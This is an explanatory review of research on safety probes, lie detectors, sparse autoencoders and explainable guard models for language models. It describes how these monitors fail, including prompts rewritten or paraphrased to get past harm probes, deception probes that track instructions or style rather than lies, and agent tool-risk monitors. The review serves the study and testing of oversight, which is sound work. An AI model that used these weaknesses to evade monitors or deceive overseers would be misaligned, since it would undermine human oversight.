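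Both results show that the collections were easy to tell apart by superficial cues, but not that the last-layer probes relied on those cues. In the toy example, a classifier that reads only H and one that reads only Q get exactly the same accuracy on the training collections. A word-count baseline that matches a probe is a good reason to be suspicious of the probe, but finding out which cue it uses still requires changing the input.

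Wang and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across 24 probes on three models, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. (The paper describes the result inconsistently in places, but its numbers make sense only if a correct verdict here means "harmless".)

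They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites to change the phrasing while keeping the content harmless. Most of the false alarms disappeared. For rewrites of AdvBench prompts, the share that the probe classified as harmless rose from 24.4% to 82.7% on Gemma 3 4B and from 26.4% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5 14B.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the probes respond to phrasing, though the edits were not very clean. GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that resemble the harmful ones, with "launder money" and "lauder clothes" as an example. Some rewrites were probably close to nonsense, and paraphrasing may have removed the nonsense along with the original phrasing. The experiments also didn't include paraphrases of the original harmful prompts. If the probes still flagged those, they would be responding to content as well as phrasing. The probes did respond to the harmful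 words to some extent, since replacing them got 8% to 37% of the prompts past the probes.

Wang and colleagues also ran their probes on the safe prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote to resemble unsafe ones, such as the question about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words like "kill", which is plausible, but these prompts also differ from the harmless training prompts in other ways. For instance, many are short questions, and a probe that responds to questions would flag them even without an alarming word. Comparing each prompt with a version that replaces "kill" with "start" would distinguish the two explanations.

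### Is the problem in the probes or in their data?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They found similar failures with logistic regression, with a small neural network, in early, middle and late layers, and in models without safety training. But all of these probes were trained on the same kind of data, in which harm and phrasing went together, so a different classifier couldn't reliably learn to separate them. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what probes learn from that data, but much weaker evidence about what activations contain.

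Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the models have the missing information. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on each of four collections. This makes it hard to blame the probes' failures on the models' inability to recognise harm. It doesn't prove that a probe could have found the answer in the activations it used, because asking the question changes the activations.

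A probe from Cunningham and colleagues suggests what linear probes can do with better training. It reads the activations of every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and scores every token, so a filter can stop a reply midway. The researchers trained it on synthetic chatbot conversations based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Each exchange had a single label, although a harmful exchange can begin innocently. With an ordinary loss, the probe would be penalised for correctly giving the innocent opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the log-odds over 16 tokens at a time, which gives a value z at each position, and weighted the loss at position t by

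$$\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

If an exchange has two positions, with log-odds of −3 and +3, their weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%, so the innocent first position hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises confident false alarms. Leaving out either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get dangerous information out of a chatbot, none of whom had contributed training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe outperformed a small separate classifier and almost matched a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

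The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores had with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe therefore seems to respond to something that the separate classifiers partly miss. Nobody knows what that is, and some of the difference may arise because the probe reads a different underlying model.

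This result makes it hard to argue that linear probes can't generalise beyond their training examples. It doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the layers, tokens, loss and underlying model all differ from those in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The attacks also stayed within the subject area of the training data, and the evidence comes from the company's own private tests. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which suggests that it may still rely on a shortcut, responding partly to scientific subject matter.

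### Pairs that differ in a few words

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, observe that the labels in many public safety datasets can be predicted from the words alone, and that probes on some of them are nearly perfect after training on 32 examples. They built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which the two examples share all their text except the part that decides the label. For example, one harmful request asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless version asks the same thing about "stage money".

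The datasets cover truth, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations, general harm, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the jailbreak and prompt injection datasets, both members of a pair are inside the same jailbreak template or injected document, so a probe can't use the template or document to tell them apart. Wu and Wei also tracked words that kept appearing on only one side of the harm pairs and put them on the other side in later pairs.

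They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, and measured the error as 1 − AUROC. On the truth task, with Cunningham and colleagues' type of probe and the Qwen2.5 family, the error with a million labels roughly followed

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling the size multiplies this error by 0.86. The measured values fell from 0.18 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. With D labels, the error was approximately

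$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 800 labels, this gives about 0.35, or an AUROC of 0.65, which isn't far above guessing. Wang and colleagues' probes were trained on at most about 800 prompts, yet were over 98% accurate. The comparison is rough because the tasks and probes differ, but it suggests that the high accuracy owed a lot to how easy the classes in the public collections are to separate.

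This mainly adds evidence that activations carry information about truth and harm beyond the phrasing of a collection, and that a linear probe can extract it better from larger models. The formulas are also useful for planning. When fitted to the smaller models in a family, they predicted a probe's error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. But Wu and Wei tested each probe on new pairs from the same dataset as its training pairs, so a probe can do well on their test and still fail on harmful prompts from a new source. This is a particular concern for the harm pairs because Claude wrote them and may have left patterns in them that a probe could learn from a million labels.

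### Lie detectors trained on instructions

Training data are even harder to get for probes that detect lies, because researchers first have to make a model lie, usually by telling it to. In a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, a probe learns from true statements that follow an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The same statements follow both instructions, and the probe uses only activations from before each statement's last few tokens. The label therefore records which instruction came first, and the model doesn't need to lie.

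In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this type on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the statements, 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

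Probes trained with the standard pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On a dataset that tests whether models stay truthful under pressure, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. Using a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. With the best pair for each dataset, the average was 0.797, but this overstates what a developer could expect, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 23 pairs after seeing the results. They conclude that these probes detect intent to deceive, which comes in several kinds. However, the choice of instructions would matter just as much if the probes detected traces of the instructions' wording.

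In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer anyway. If a probe responds to lies, it should give these failed lies lower scores than real ones. On the two models he examined, however, the probes distinguished failed lies from honest answers as well as they distinguished real lies from honest answers, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both comparisons.

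So these probes respond to the instruction to deceive, or to some internal state that the instruction produces, whether or not the model then answers falsely. Kumar thinks the instruction is the more likely explanation but doesn't rule out that the state is an intent to deceive. The difference matters because a probe that detects the instruction might give no warning when a model lies without being told to.

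He did rule out the possibility that the probes merely measure how uncertain the model is about its next word. Removing the part of the score that this uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Setting truth against other cues

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on cases where a false answer is the expected one. They asked three open models factual questions in two ways. A standard system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) described a helpful assistant, and others described one of 15 characters who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The resulting dataset has 8,916 responses. By their definition, a false answer is a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if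 it fits the character.

Most of the probes did fairly well when each response followed its original system prompt, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But in that setup all the true answers follow the assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. When von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, several probes did much worse.

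They then built three datasets in which truth points one way and another cue points the other way:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt includes examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- *Persona belief.* The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
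- *Instruction compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes in the wrong format, "(13)", and the wrong answer in the right one, "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probes and a new one, each described by its training data. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every false answer as more truthful than every true one.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
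|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
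| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, and nearly all failed on compliance. An AUROC of 0.032 is much more informative than 0.5, which is chance, because it means the probe ranked the correctly formatted wrong answer as more truthful about 97% of the time. On these examples, the probe was therefore an excellent detector of compliance. This isn't surprising, since models are trained to be honest and a truthful answer is usually also the compliant one.

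Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true and false statements about cities, translations and chemical elements, plus questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer incorrectly. They labelled both possible answers to each question as true or false. In these examples the false answer follows the system prompt, and the models gave it more than 99% of the probability. Including these questions corresponds to adding the harmless questions and harmful commands to the toy probe's training data.

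These training data were designed to break the link between truth and the other cues, so the perfect scores on the three tests are less impressive than they look. The 0.976 on answers after a character prompt is better evidence, because the probe's training data included no flat-earther or medieval physician. But the true answer was again the unlikely and non-compliant one, so this test partly repeats the same challenge.

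Other misleading cues probably remain. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three cue tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed a character prompt. Something other than the three cues must have caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues expect their own probe to have similar weaknesses.

### Sarcasm, actors and pirates

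A statement can be false without deceiving anyone. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on sarcasm, on a game of "wrong answers only", and on lines that a model recites, translates or paraphrases on request. In one example, the model plays an actor in rehearsal and repeats the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The probes often had high false positive rates on these examples. A student could use the same words to lie to a teacher, so a probe that flags the actor may be responding to the words of an excuse.

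Whether some of these are false alarms depends on the definition of a lie. Gupta and colleagues count a false belief voiced by a medieval peasant as honest, because the model is playing a character and isn't trying to fool anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false belief as a lie, because it could mislead a user regardless of why the model produced it. Flagging either character is a mistake only under the first definition, so the probe's error rate is meaningful only after someone chooses a definition.

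A lie detector can also fail when the model answers in a different style. Kumar asked the Gemma 3 models to answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and a robotic tone. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.993 on ordinary answers to an average of 0.485 across the eight styles.

He then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. Encouragingly, the average AUROC on the unseen styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.921 to 0.983 on the largest model.

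The extra styles don't explain the whole rise from 0.485 to 0.983, although Kumar's summary seems to suggest they do. Kumar had also moved the probe on the largest model to a different layer, where a probe without any style training already averaged 0.921 on the four test styles. The improved probes may still respond to the instruction to deceive, in a form that survives a change of style. Testing that would require examples of models that lie without being told to.

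## Can a classifier's internal features be given reliable names?

Two methods are meant to describe a score more fully than a probe's single name does, by relating it to several named concepts, such as weapons, passwords or fiction. Concept activation vectors use concepts that the user chooses, while sparse autoencoders learn features during training that a person or a language model names afterwards. With either method, the name can be wrong even when the number attached to it is computed correctly.

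### Concepts that the user chooses

Suppose a user wants to know whether a guard model's score depends on the concept of computing. The user collects some texts about computing and some unrelated texts, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's weights give a direction v, the concept activation vector, which points towards the computing texts. TCAV, the method that Adebayo and colleagues tested on X-rays, measures how the score g changes when an input's activations h(x) move slightly in that direction:

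$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

It then reports the share of inputs for which S is positive. Users normally repeat the procedure with randomly chosen texts to check that the concept does better than chance.

The toy classifier shows what can go wrong. Suppose its activations are K, for the word "kill", and P, for a computing word. A clean vector for computing would point along P alone. But if every computing text the user collected is about killing a process, and the unrelated texts never contain "kill", the vector points equally along K and P.

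| Prompt | S, clean vector | S, mixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | 0 | +0.49 |
| How do I kill a person? | −0.60 | +0.07 |
| How do I start a Python process? | 0 | +0.07 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | −0.60 | −0.35 |

The clean vector correctly shows that computing words lower the score when "kill" is present. The mixed vector has the same name but suggests that computing raises the score of three out of four prompts. A concept activation vector is a probe, so the examples used to train it matter as much as they do for any other probe.

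The user also has to think of the right concept, as Adebayo and colleagues' planted shortcuts showed.

### Features that a sparse autoencoder proposes

A single coordinate of an activation vector often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that a language model represents more features than it has coordinates, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions without any labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

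$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function f typically sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one unit, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second, the sparsity penalty, favours using little total activation.

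For example, suppose x is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two units rebuild x exactly, but so does an activation of 2 on the third. The penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single unit, so training favors the single unit. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations.

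Neither objective involves danger or any other human concept. Researchers hope that if a small number of directions can reconstruct an activation, the model also uses those directions.

### From a unit to a label and a classifier

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of units, so language models usually write the labels:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and find the passages that activate the unit most.
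2. Ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common.
3. Give the description to a second language model, along with new passages, and ask which of them activate the unit.
4. Score the label by how often the second model is right.

Korznikov and colleagues used up to 15 passages to write each label and 100 to test it. Half of the test passages activated the unit, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

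Turning units into a classifier takes little extra work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared each unit's average activation on positive and negative examples, kept the k units with the largest differences, and trained a logistic regression on them. With k = 8, the classifier consists of eight labeled units and their weights, so it looks as readable as a small word-counting model, provided the labels are right.

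Some labels are wrong. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single unit identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Other labels are too broad. A unit labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms found the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase. The label correctly described the passages used to write it, but a developer who relied on it would expect the classifier to work in French.

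### Firing is not the same as mattering

Three claims about a unit each need their own evidence: it fires on dangerous text, its label describes when it fires, and the classifier's score depends on it. For example, a unit may fire on nearly every request for bomb-making instructions, and the label "explosives" may predict its activation perfectly. But if the classifier gives the unit a weight of zero, the unit doesn't affect the score, though the score could still depend on explosives through other units.

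In a linear classifier on units, as in one on word counts, each unit changes the log-odds by its weight times the change in its activation. For example, a unit with a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the log-odds if its activation rises by 4, while a unit with a weight of 5 adds nothing if its activation stays the same.

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) applied this formula to safety classifiers on two open models. They varied prompts with irrelevant context, formatting wrappers or small edits, and looked for units whose activation repeatedly moved in the same direction. On new versions of the prompts, these units contributed about twice as much to the change in score as the units with the largest weights. Ranking units by weight can therefore miss units that change the score when a prompt is presented differently.

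A short list of units can also be incomplete. The 20 units that Mei and Ma selected carried 43% of the total absolute contribution on Gemma 3 4B and 56% on Llama 3.1 8B, so even perfect labels for all 20 would leave roughly half of the change unexplained. The formula also covers only classifiers that are linear in the units. For a guard model, researchers again have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

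### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and expected a classifier built on a few meaningful units to be less likely to learn shortcuts than an ordinary linear probe.

The training data combined harmful prompts from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, it included some harmful prompts wrapped in jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that contained the text of harmful ones, such as a request only to count the words in that text. The test on unseen data used other collections, including AdvBench, with new jailbreaks and new harmless transformations, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, and this test had 3,850.

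The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out examples from the training collections and above 0.999 on the unseen data. No single unit could fit the training set. Classifiers with around 20 units fit it and worked well on held-out examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unseen data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

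Some of the loss came from the autoencoder itself. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, its AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unseen data. The reconstruction apparently lacked information that mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt.

The linear probe worked well, while Wang and colleagues' probes missed almost all of AdvBench in the worst cases. The training data probably explain much of the difference, since the linear probe's data included harmless requests that contained harmful text, and several formatting cues had been removed. But the study has no comparison with a probe trained on the uncleaned data, so it's hard to say how much the cleaning contributed.

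The team lowered the priority of research on improving sparse autoencoders because of several negative results, both its own and other groups'. It did not conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless, and it kept them as a tool.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment does not test whether the units are good. He argued that even if an autoencoder perfectly decomposed a model's activations, a classifier restricted to a few units might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. One of the team replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a large gap between the classifier and the probe counts against the method. Both points seem right. The result is strong evidence against using these units as a harm detector, but it does not show whether the units are meaningless or harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of them. Marks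 thought a fairer test would have a person read the labels and remove the units that look irrelevant.

### Harder conditions, and removing suspicious units

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a version of that test as part of a much larger comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety, and looked for conditions in which an ordinary probe might struggle:

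- *Scarce data.* Between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Unbalanced classes.* Between 5% and 95% of examples positive.
- *Wrong labels.* Up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- *Shifted inputs.* Test prompts in another language, for instance, or with altered names.

The tests on scarce and unbalanced data simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding sparse-autoencoder classifiers to those methods brought no average improvement. The tests on wrong labels and shifted inputs, where validation data would be misleading, compared the classifiers directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. Logistic regression did better on average. The autoencoder classifiers did better on some individual tasks, so a study of one dataset could easily have reached a more favourable conclusion.

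To test whether shortcuts explained the poor results on shifted inputs, the researchers took three of the worst tasks and had a language model rank eight units by how relevant their labels sounded. Keeping only the top-ranked unit raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. The paper describes a rise of 0.077 on the third task but concludes that this task needs all eight units, which makes sense only if the AUC fell. Choosing units by their labels therefore helped in two cases, but the gains were small compared with what the classifiers had lost on the shifted inputs, because a unit with a relevant label can still fail on them. The living-room unit, for example, had the most relevant label but still failed in French.

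### Finding faults in the data

Sparse autoencoders did better at revealing problems with datasets. While looking for the units that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench, Smith and colleagues found one that seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and saw that only Alpaca, the harmless dataset, contained questions. They doubted they would have noticed this possible shortcut from linear probes alone.

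Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. One unit had an AUC of 0.82 on the task but fired mainly on punctuation. The machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. However, when they ran an ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, its highest-scoring tokens also pointed to punctuation. Smith and colleagues accept that this simpler method would probably have found their question marks too.

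The other example is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A unit that fired on ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels, and often the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also raised the suspicion that some labels were wrong. But when three language models relabelled a sample by majority vote, the unit was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that had originally been mislabelled. One likely reason is that the unit was trained without labels, so it had fewer opportunities to learn their errors.

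A label used for debugging a dataset only has to suggest something to check. If "question marks" had been a bad description, anyone could have seen that by looking at the prompts. An auditor who uses the same label to explain why a filter blocked someone cannot check it as easily.

### Good scores from nearly random features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, some much more often than others. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 units.

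All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all common ones. This is worrying for safety work because signs of a rare danger may be uncommon too. In an easier test where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the failure is not inevitable. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the units match the true features.

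On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, they compared normal autoencoders with versions whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on standard tests:

| Test | Normal | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with the best single unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

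The "near random" directions could still change somewhat during training. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so up to 36% of its squared length could change. The encoder could also learn when each unit should fire. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder completely, only about 30% of units had labels that scored above 0.7. The label score can therefore detect some bad dictionaries, but a score near 0.9 is weak evidence that a unit corresponds to something the model represents.

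### Important units that vanish on retraining

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes another way for a dictionary to look better than it is. Some language models produce a few enormous activation values, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction and little else will get an excellent score for variance explained. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

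The dominant direction also distorts rankings of units. Several units partly aligned with this direction can combine in many ways to reconstruct it, and each training run finds a different set. Delisle and Tan ranked units by how much the language model's predictions got worse when they set each unit to zero. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked units had no match in a second training run. For 50 units chosen at random, the number would have been 19 to 27. So a large effect on the model's predictions is not enough to show that a unit is a stable feature worth naming.

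In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the share of recurring top units to between 73% and 99.5%. For an existing dictionary, excluding the few units aligned with that direction from the ranking worked about as well.

The Gemma 2 models mostly did not have this problem, with 87% and 92% of top units recurring before any correction. Massive activations therefore probably don't explain the disappointing results of Smith et al. and Kantamneni et al., who mainly studied Gemma 2 9B.

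### Changing a reward model's training data

The best evidence that named units can be useful for safety comes from experiments that act on them. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that training can favour the better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Shi and colleagues trained one on about 102,000 pairs from safety datasets, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units on its activations.

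For each unit i, they added up its activations over the preferred responses (h⁺) and the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all units and keeps rarely active units from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top units for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating. They used these units to find the training pairs in which the preferred response looked much safer than the rejected one, swapped the preference in those pairs, and trained a new reward model. If the units really track safety, this should damage the new model's judgement of safety and little else.

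The table gives benchmark scores for the smaller of two reward models after they swapped 5% of the pairs.

| Pairs swapped | Safety | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| Random | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| Chosen by the reward model's own scores | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| Chosen by the 32 units | 71.76 | 91.34 |

The damage was highly specific, and the larger model showed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues also removed the pairs that the units ranked least safe, which made up 4% of the data. This raised the safety score from 92.30 to 94.20, an encouraging but small gain, given that random removals moved the score by about a point.

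This is good evidence that the 32 units together identify the pairs from which a model learns safety. It doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, because neither rival method specifically targeted safety. It is also only indirect evidence about why the original reward model scored a particular response as it did, because the tests trained new models on altered data instead of switching units off in the original.

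The top-ranked unit shows how a single label can mislead. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, so someone who had only the label would expect the unit to count against a response. But its s was +0.59, meaning its total activation was almost four times as high on the preferred responses as on the rejected ones, or higher. Perhaps it fires when a response discusses harmful material in order to refuse or criticise it.

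### Monitoring an agent's tools

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used named units to monitor software agents. Just before an agent acts, one classifier predicts whether the agent needs a tool, such as a database search, and another predicts whether the tool call will be low, medium or high risk. Both classifiers use sparse-autoencoder units from the agent's language model as inputs.

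The first classifier was right 75.3% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% on Gemma 3 27B. The risk classifier's accuracy was 90.3% and 88.5%, but always answering "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7% because most calls were low risk. The risk classifier still caught about 70% of the high-risk calls on both models.

On Gemma, the top units for risk had labels about passwords, logins and authentication. Tatsat and Shater had assigned the risk levels using groups of keywords, and they counted authentication as high risk, so the units may only reflect that rule. In that case, the labels would describe the classifier correctly but wouldn't show that it recognises dangerous actions in general.

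Tatsat and Shater also tested whether the tool-need classifier depended on its top units by setting them to zero. On GPT-OSS, zeroing ten units reversed 4 of 10 decisions, while zeroing random units had a negligible effect. On Gemma, zeroing 200 units reversed only 1 of 10. Ten decisions per model give only a rough estimate, but the test measures dependence directly, which a label cannot do. It measures the effect on the monitor's decisions, not the agent's.

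Probes on the raw activations predicted both targets better on held-out data from the same source. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because auditors can inspect named units. How much this helps auditors depends on the names, and one of the top risk units on GPT-OSS was labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges".

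## Can a guard model explain its own verdict?

A developer can train a guard model to output reasons for its verdicts instead of interpreting its internal features. These reasons come in different forms, and some could not have affected the verdict.

- *Reasoning before the verdict.* GuardReasoner, an open guard model, writes about 265 tokens of reasoning and then its verdict. A language model computes each token from the text before it, so the reasoning can change the verdict, though it doesn't have to.
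- *A rationale after the verdict.* ThinkGuard, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) include in the comparisons in *REALGUARD*, gives its verdict first. The rationale can't have influenced that verdict, but it may still describe the reason correctly.
- *Highlighted words.* LEG, the "lightweight explainable guardrail" that Islam and Surdeanu built, has one output for the verdict and another that marks words as safe or unsafe. The two outputs work side by side, and neither receives the other's result.

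### How LEG learns to highlight words

LEG starts with a text encoder, which turns each token of a prompt into a vector h. The verdict output takes a weighted average of these vectors, with learned weights α that add up to 1, and applies a linear classifier to it. The word output applies another linear classifier to each vector separately:

$$\text{verdict} = \text{softmax}\Big(W_p\sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b_p\Big), \qquad \text{word}_i = \text{softmax}(W_t h_i + b_t)$$

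Public safety datasets label whole prompts, not words, so Islam and Surdeanu had GPT-4o-mini produce the word labels. Because language models tend to accept a question's premise, the researchers asked about every prompt twice, once why it is considered safe and once why it is considered unsafe. They kept a prompt's word labels only if GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict both times, and then only the words that appeared in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the unsafe words were "hack" and "steal personal data". "Account" appeared in just one answer, so it counted as safe. Between 66% and 86% of the prompts in each dataset got word labels this way, and LEG learned only the verdict from the rest.

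Training minimises a joint loss:

$$\frac{L_{\text{verdict}}}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{L_{\text{words}}}{2\sigma_2^2} + \log\sigma_1 + \log\sigma_2$$

The model learns σ₁ and σ₂ along with its other parameters. For a given loss L, the best σ² is L, so the output with the larger loss gets the smaller weight and can't dominate training.

Within each part, the usual loss for an example is multiplied by 1 + δ(1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and δ measures how one-sidedly a word occurs in safe or unsafe contexts. With δ = 0.8 and γ = 2, a word with p = 0.9 keeps almost its ordinary loss, while one with p = 0.2 has its loss multiplied by about 1.5. The factor seems to help modestly, as the full loss did better than a version without it in 22 of 36 comparisons.

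Islam and Surdeanu trained versions of their model with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version, trained and tested on the same dataset. For comparison, it includes the same encoder trained without the word output, and the words that LIME and SHAP picked out for that plain classifier.

| Dataset | Verdict, LEG | Verdict, no word output | Words, LEG | Words, SHAP | Words, LIME |
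|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 79.6 | 45.9 | 31.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
| ToxicChat | 78.6 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 17.7 |

Learning to highlight words did not make the large LEG model's verdicts worse. They were nearly as good as those of WildGuard, a much larger model that scored 88.9 on WildGuardMix. The smallest LEG model scored 84.2 on AEGIS2.0 but only 57.8 on ToxicChat.

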